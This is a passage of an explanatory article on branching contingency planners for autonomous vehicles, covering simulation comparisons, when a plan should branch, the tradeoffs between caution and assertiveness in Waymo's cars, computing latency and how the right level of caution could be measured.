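The branching plan avoids most of this delay. The ego car eases off for up to 1.06 s. If the other driver stops, the ego car returns to 15 m/s, having lost about 0.1 s. If the other driver pulls out, the ego car brakes at 6 m/s² and stops at the driveway. When pulling out is very unlikely, the ego car can hold its speed for 0.75 s. A driver who appears to have stopped for good and then sets off can still cause a crash, because the ego car has already committed to driving past.

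Branching is a way to structure a plan, so a planner can combine it with any of the other rules. Hagedorn and colleagues describe planners that use the worst case for the opening segment, which the car will certainly drive, and expected cost for the later part, which the car can still change.

### What branching gained in simulation

*RACP* compares these approaches at a simulated T-junction without traffic rules. Two other vehicles reach the junction first. One may go straight or turn left, and the other may yield or turn left. The branching plans cover 5 s and split after 2.4 s. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

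| Planner | Distance travelled | Collision rate | Smallest distance to another vehicle | Strongest acceleration or braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely future only | 96.6 m | 3.9% | 1.06 m | 1.4 m/s² |
| Branching, beliefs updated | 91.3 m | 0% | 1.58 m | 2.9 m/s² |
| Branching, forecaster's own probabilities | 85.6 m | 0% | 1.94 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| One plan for the worst case | 83.2 m | 0% | 2.08 m | 1.2 m/s² |

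When the planner branched and revised its probabilities as the other vehicles moved, the car travelled 10% further than with the worst-case plan, without a collision, but it braked harder and left smaller gaps. Branching without those revisions gained only 3%, so most of the extra distance came from the revisions.

In 30 runs of an overtaking manoeuvre, the worst-case planner never overtook. A branching planner that minimized expected cost took 4.7 s, and *RACP*'s planner took 3.8 s. The paper suggests that the expected-cost planner overreacted to unlikely branches.

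The simulated drivers may have been more cooperative than real ones, because they became more likely to choose whatever manoeuvre avoided the ego car's planned path. In one overtaking run, the ego car swerved towards the other lane twice, and the driver there slowed down and let it in. Real drivers might not, so the test is better evidence of how the planners compare than of how safe any of them would be on a road.

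### When to branch

If a plan branches too early, the ego car commits before it knows what the other driver is doing. In the T-junction test, *RACP*'s planner could not find a plan within its risk limit when the branching time was 2 s or less, and fell back on the least risky path available. If a plan branches too late, the car has to stay ready for every future for longer. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* that a plan that doesn't branch before its horizon is the same as a single worst-case plan.

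Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, calculate the latest moment at which the ego car can decide. For each forecast future, they work out the corridor of positions the car could safely occupy over time. The car can delay its decision as long as it can still stay inside every corridor until the end of the plan. For a car holding its speed in the driveway scene, this gives the 0.75 s calculated above.

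Other planners branch once the forecasts differ enough to tell apart. Zheng and colleagues give the example of treating a driver's intention as settled once its probability exceeds 95%. But a driver who is 95% likely to wait still has a 5% chance of pulling out, which is 25 times the braking threshold of 0.2%. A statistical trigger can therefore make the planner branch before the forecast is certain enough to act on safely.

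A single branching time doesn't work well when there are several drivers, because one driver's intention may become clear long before another's. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) therefore divides the plan at several times, as each source of uncertainty disappears. More branches also require more computation. If a planner allowed three reactions at each of 16 steps, it would have to consider 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, futures. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) lets the tree of futures branch only during the first steps. If branching stops after two steps, the example has nine futures, but the planner can't prepare for a driver who changes course later.

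*CoPlanner* (2025) uses a neural network to sample several short openings and several continuations of each, then looks for an ego path that works across the continuations. Zheng and colleagues note that its branching time is fixed, that it weights all continuations equally, and that it doesn't guarantee the car can continue safely after the plan ends.

### The price of caution

Late braking shifts some of the risk to the driver behind. Suppose that driver follows 18 m back at 15 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². If the ego car starts braking at once at 3.75 m/s², the driver behind has 1.95 s to react. If the ego car holds its speed and then brakes at 6 m/s², the driver has 1.2 s after the brake lights come on. Slowing gently before braking hard gives an attentive driver an earlier warning, but a driver who misses the gentle slowing has only 0.9 s after the hard braking begins, because the gap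 has already shrunk.

Unnecessary braking has led to rear-end collisions, as the investigation of Zoox's cars showed. Operators publish crash rates but rarely report how often their cars brake hard for no reason or hold up traffic, so most of the evidence about these problems comes from individual cases. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move* reports that a woman spent 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars that did not move at a green light, and called the police. That is one person's account, and it doesn't show whether caution or some other fault stopped the cars.

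Waymo decided that its cars had been too passive. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, says the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive", which was necessary to expand the service in busy San Francisco. He says overly passive cars disrupt traffic. For example, a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck should cross a double yellow line to pass it, as a human driver would, and Waymo's cars now do.

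One passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymo downtown, after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle, but that the cars now manage as well as an Uber driver. However, a pedestrian described a Waymo that began accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it, and police in San Bruno stopped another for an illegal U-turn. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) also mentions abrupt lane changes, but it is an interview with Bindley, so it adds little independent evidence.

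Waymo told Bindley that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse than human drivers. The figure comes from 100 million driverless miles, many of them driven before the change, so it doesn't show how driving more assertively affected safety.

In November 2026, California regulators banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after several incidents, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. In one of them, a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended interstate driving nationwide and recalled its software. These events show that regulators may respond to a few conspicuous failures by banning cars from much more road than a cautious planner would have avoided. They don't prove that the cars had become too assertive, because a car that doesn't recognize a roadblock will drive past it however cautious its planner is.

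### Where the computing time goes

The software has to encode the scene, predict possible futures and then check the ego car's options against them. Companies rarely publish timings from the computers in their cars, so most published figures come from desktop machines. The table shows how far the ego car travels in each of these times at 15 m/s.

| Task | Hardware | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
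| Forecast from 5 s of history (Zhou, Qi and colleagues) | Desktop graphics card | 0.140 s | 2.1 m |
| Forecast from 1 s of history, same network | Desktop graphics card | 0.268 s | 4.0 m |
| Branching plan, one other vehicle (*RACP*) | Desktop or laptop processor | 0.135 s | 2.0 m |
| Branching plan, three other vehicles (*RACP*) | Desktop or laptop processor | 0.204 s | 3.1 m |
| Reachable sets (Koschi and Althoff) | Computer in a test BMW | about 0.01 s | 0.15 m |

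The forecasting times come from *Recover to Predict* (Zhou, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which studies road users that the sensors have only just detected. Its method adds stages to an existing forecaster, each of which estimates what the network would have learned from one more second of history. With only 1 s of history on Argoverse 2, the stages reduced the minFDE of the forecaster DeMo from 1.53 m to 1.18 m. They added only 20% more arithmetic but nearly doubled the computing time, probably because each stage has to wait for the one before.

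So if a hedge hid the creeping car until a second ago, the forecaster would be slowest when the ego car had the least time. In the driveway scene, 0.268 s of forecasting leaves 0.48 s of the 0.75 s for watching, and another 0.135 s of planning would leave 0.35 s. These tests used an NVIDIA RTX 4090, one of the fastest desktop graphics cards. A car's computer usually has less power available and must also run perception, so the same network would probably take longer there.

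Engineers can shorten the encoding stage by describing the whole scene once, in a single coordinate frame, instead of once from each agent's point of view. With eight agents, this replaces eight encodings with one. Waymo used this approach in its scaling study. The drawback, as Hagedorn and colleagues explain, is that the forecast for the creeping car can change just because the origin has moved, even though the traffic is the same. The network therefore needs more training examples and performs worse in new situations. Centring the frame on the ego car doesn't solve this problem for the other agents.

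QCNet, published in 2023, avoids most of this trade-off. It gives every agent and piece of map its own coordinate frame and describes how they are placed relative to one another. The encoding of a past moment then stays valid as the ego car moves, so when new sensor data arrive, the network can reuse its earlier encodings and encode only the latest moment. This takes memory, and the network has to process the relations between many pairs of objects. The stored encodings also depend on the tracks they came from, so if the tracker merges two tracks into one car, the network has to encode that car's history again.

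Several networks combined usually forecast better than one, but they take several times as much computation. Engineers can train a single small network to reproduce their combined forecasts, a method called distillation. The small network doesn't fully match the group. It also loses the warning of unfamiliar scenes that comes from disagreement between the networks, unless engineers train it to reproduce the spread of the group's forecasts as well as their average. A smaller network may also be accurate enough without distillation, as MTR-Mini was.

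Dropping unlikely futures saves planning time, but Wu and colleagues showed that the forecaster's own probabilities are an unreliable guide to which ones to drop. Even with perfect probabilities, dropping futures is risky. If a planner keeps three futures and drops a 2% chance that the creeping car pulls out, it will hold its speed past the driveway, although the threshold for braking is only 0.2%.

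Bouzidi and colleagues merge futures instead of dropping them. They compare the corridors that two futures leave for the ego car. At each time step, they divide the area the corridors share by the total area they cover, and then they multiply these ratios together. If the product is high enough, the two futures become one branch, and the ego car must stay in the area common to both corridors. In the driveway scene, "waits" and "stops halfway" both keep the other car out of the lane, so they would merge, while "pulls out" would remain separate. Merging more aggressively leaves a narrower corridor, which makes the ego car more cautious.

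Better algorithms speed up planning. Zheng and colleagues report that methods which divide a branching plan into parts and solve them in parallel take tens of milliseconds, both in simulation and on vehicle hardware. The speed of these methods depends on how well engineers tune them, and they will still be too slow if the tree of possible futures is large enough. Engineers can also calculate safe sets of positions and speeds in advance, outside the car, so that the car only has to run a quick check many times a second. This advance calculation becomes impractical when it has to cover many road users at once.

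A branching plan can also give a slow model time to finish. Zheng and colleagues describe a system in which a fast test flags an unusual scene, and the planner keeps a safe fallback available while a language model works out how to respond. At the driveway, easing off would give the language model about a second. If it hadn't finished by then, the ego car would have to brake without its answer.

### What would settle how much is enough

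To find how much delay the system can tolerate, researchers could keep the forecaster and planner fixed, add delays of 0.05 s, 0.1 s and so on, and let the system drive through the same difficult scenes in closed loop. The limit would be the delay at which collisions or hard braking started to increase. Tran and colleagues ran a similar experiment with slower simulation steps, but it changed the time available for planning rather than the age of the data. Companies would also need to report their slowest forecasts as well as the average, because a forecaster that usually takes 0.14 s might need 0.4 s at crowded junctions, where delay matters most.

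The right level of caution is harder to determine because the most important outcomes are rare. An operator could use the randomized comparison suggested for forecasters to test a more assertive setting against a more cautious one. It would need about 1,500 events per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in event rates. Suppose hard braking happens once in 1,000 miles and an injury crash once in a million. At one million miles a week per group, about Waymo's pace in late 2025, the comparison would take a week and a half for hard braking and 29 years for injury crashes.

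A fleet could therefore quickly measure the delay that caution causes, but it would have to use near misses and simulation to estimate most of the safety benefit. Even with perfect estimates, someone would still have to decide how many hours of delay a prevented crash is worth. In every planner, the crash penalty or risk limit already sets this tradeoff, and companies could publish those numbers so that regulators and the public can judge them.
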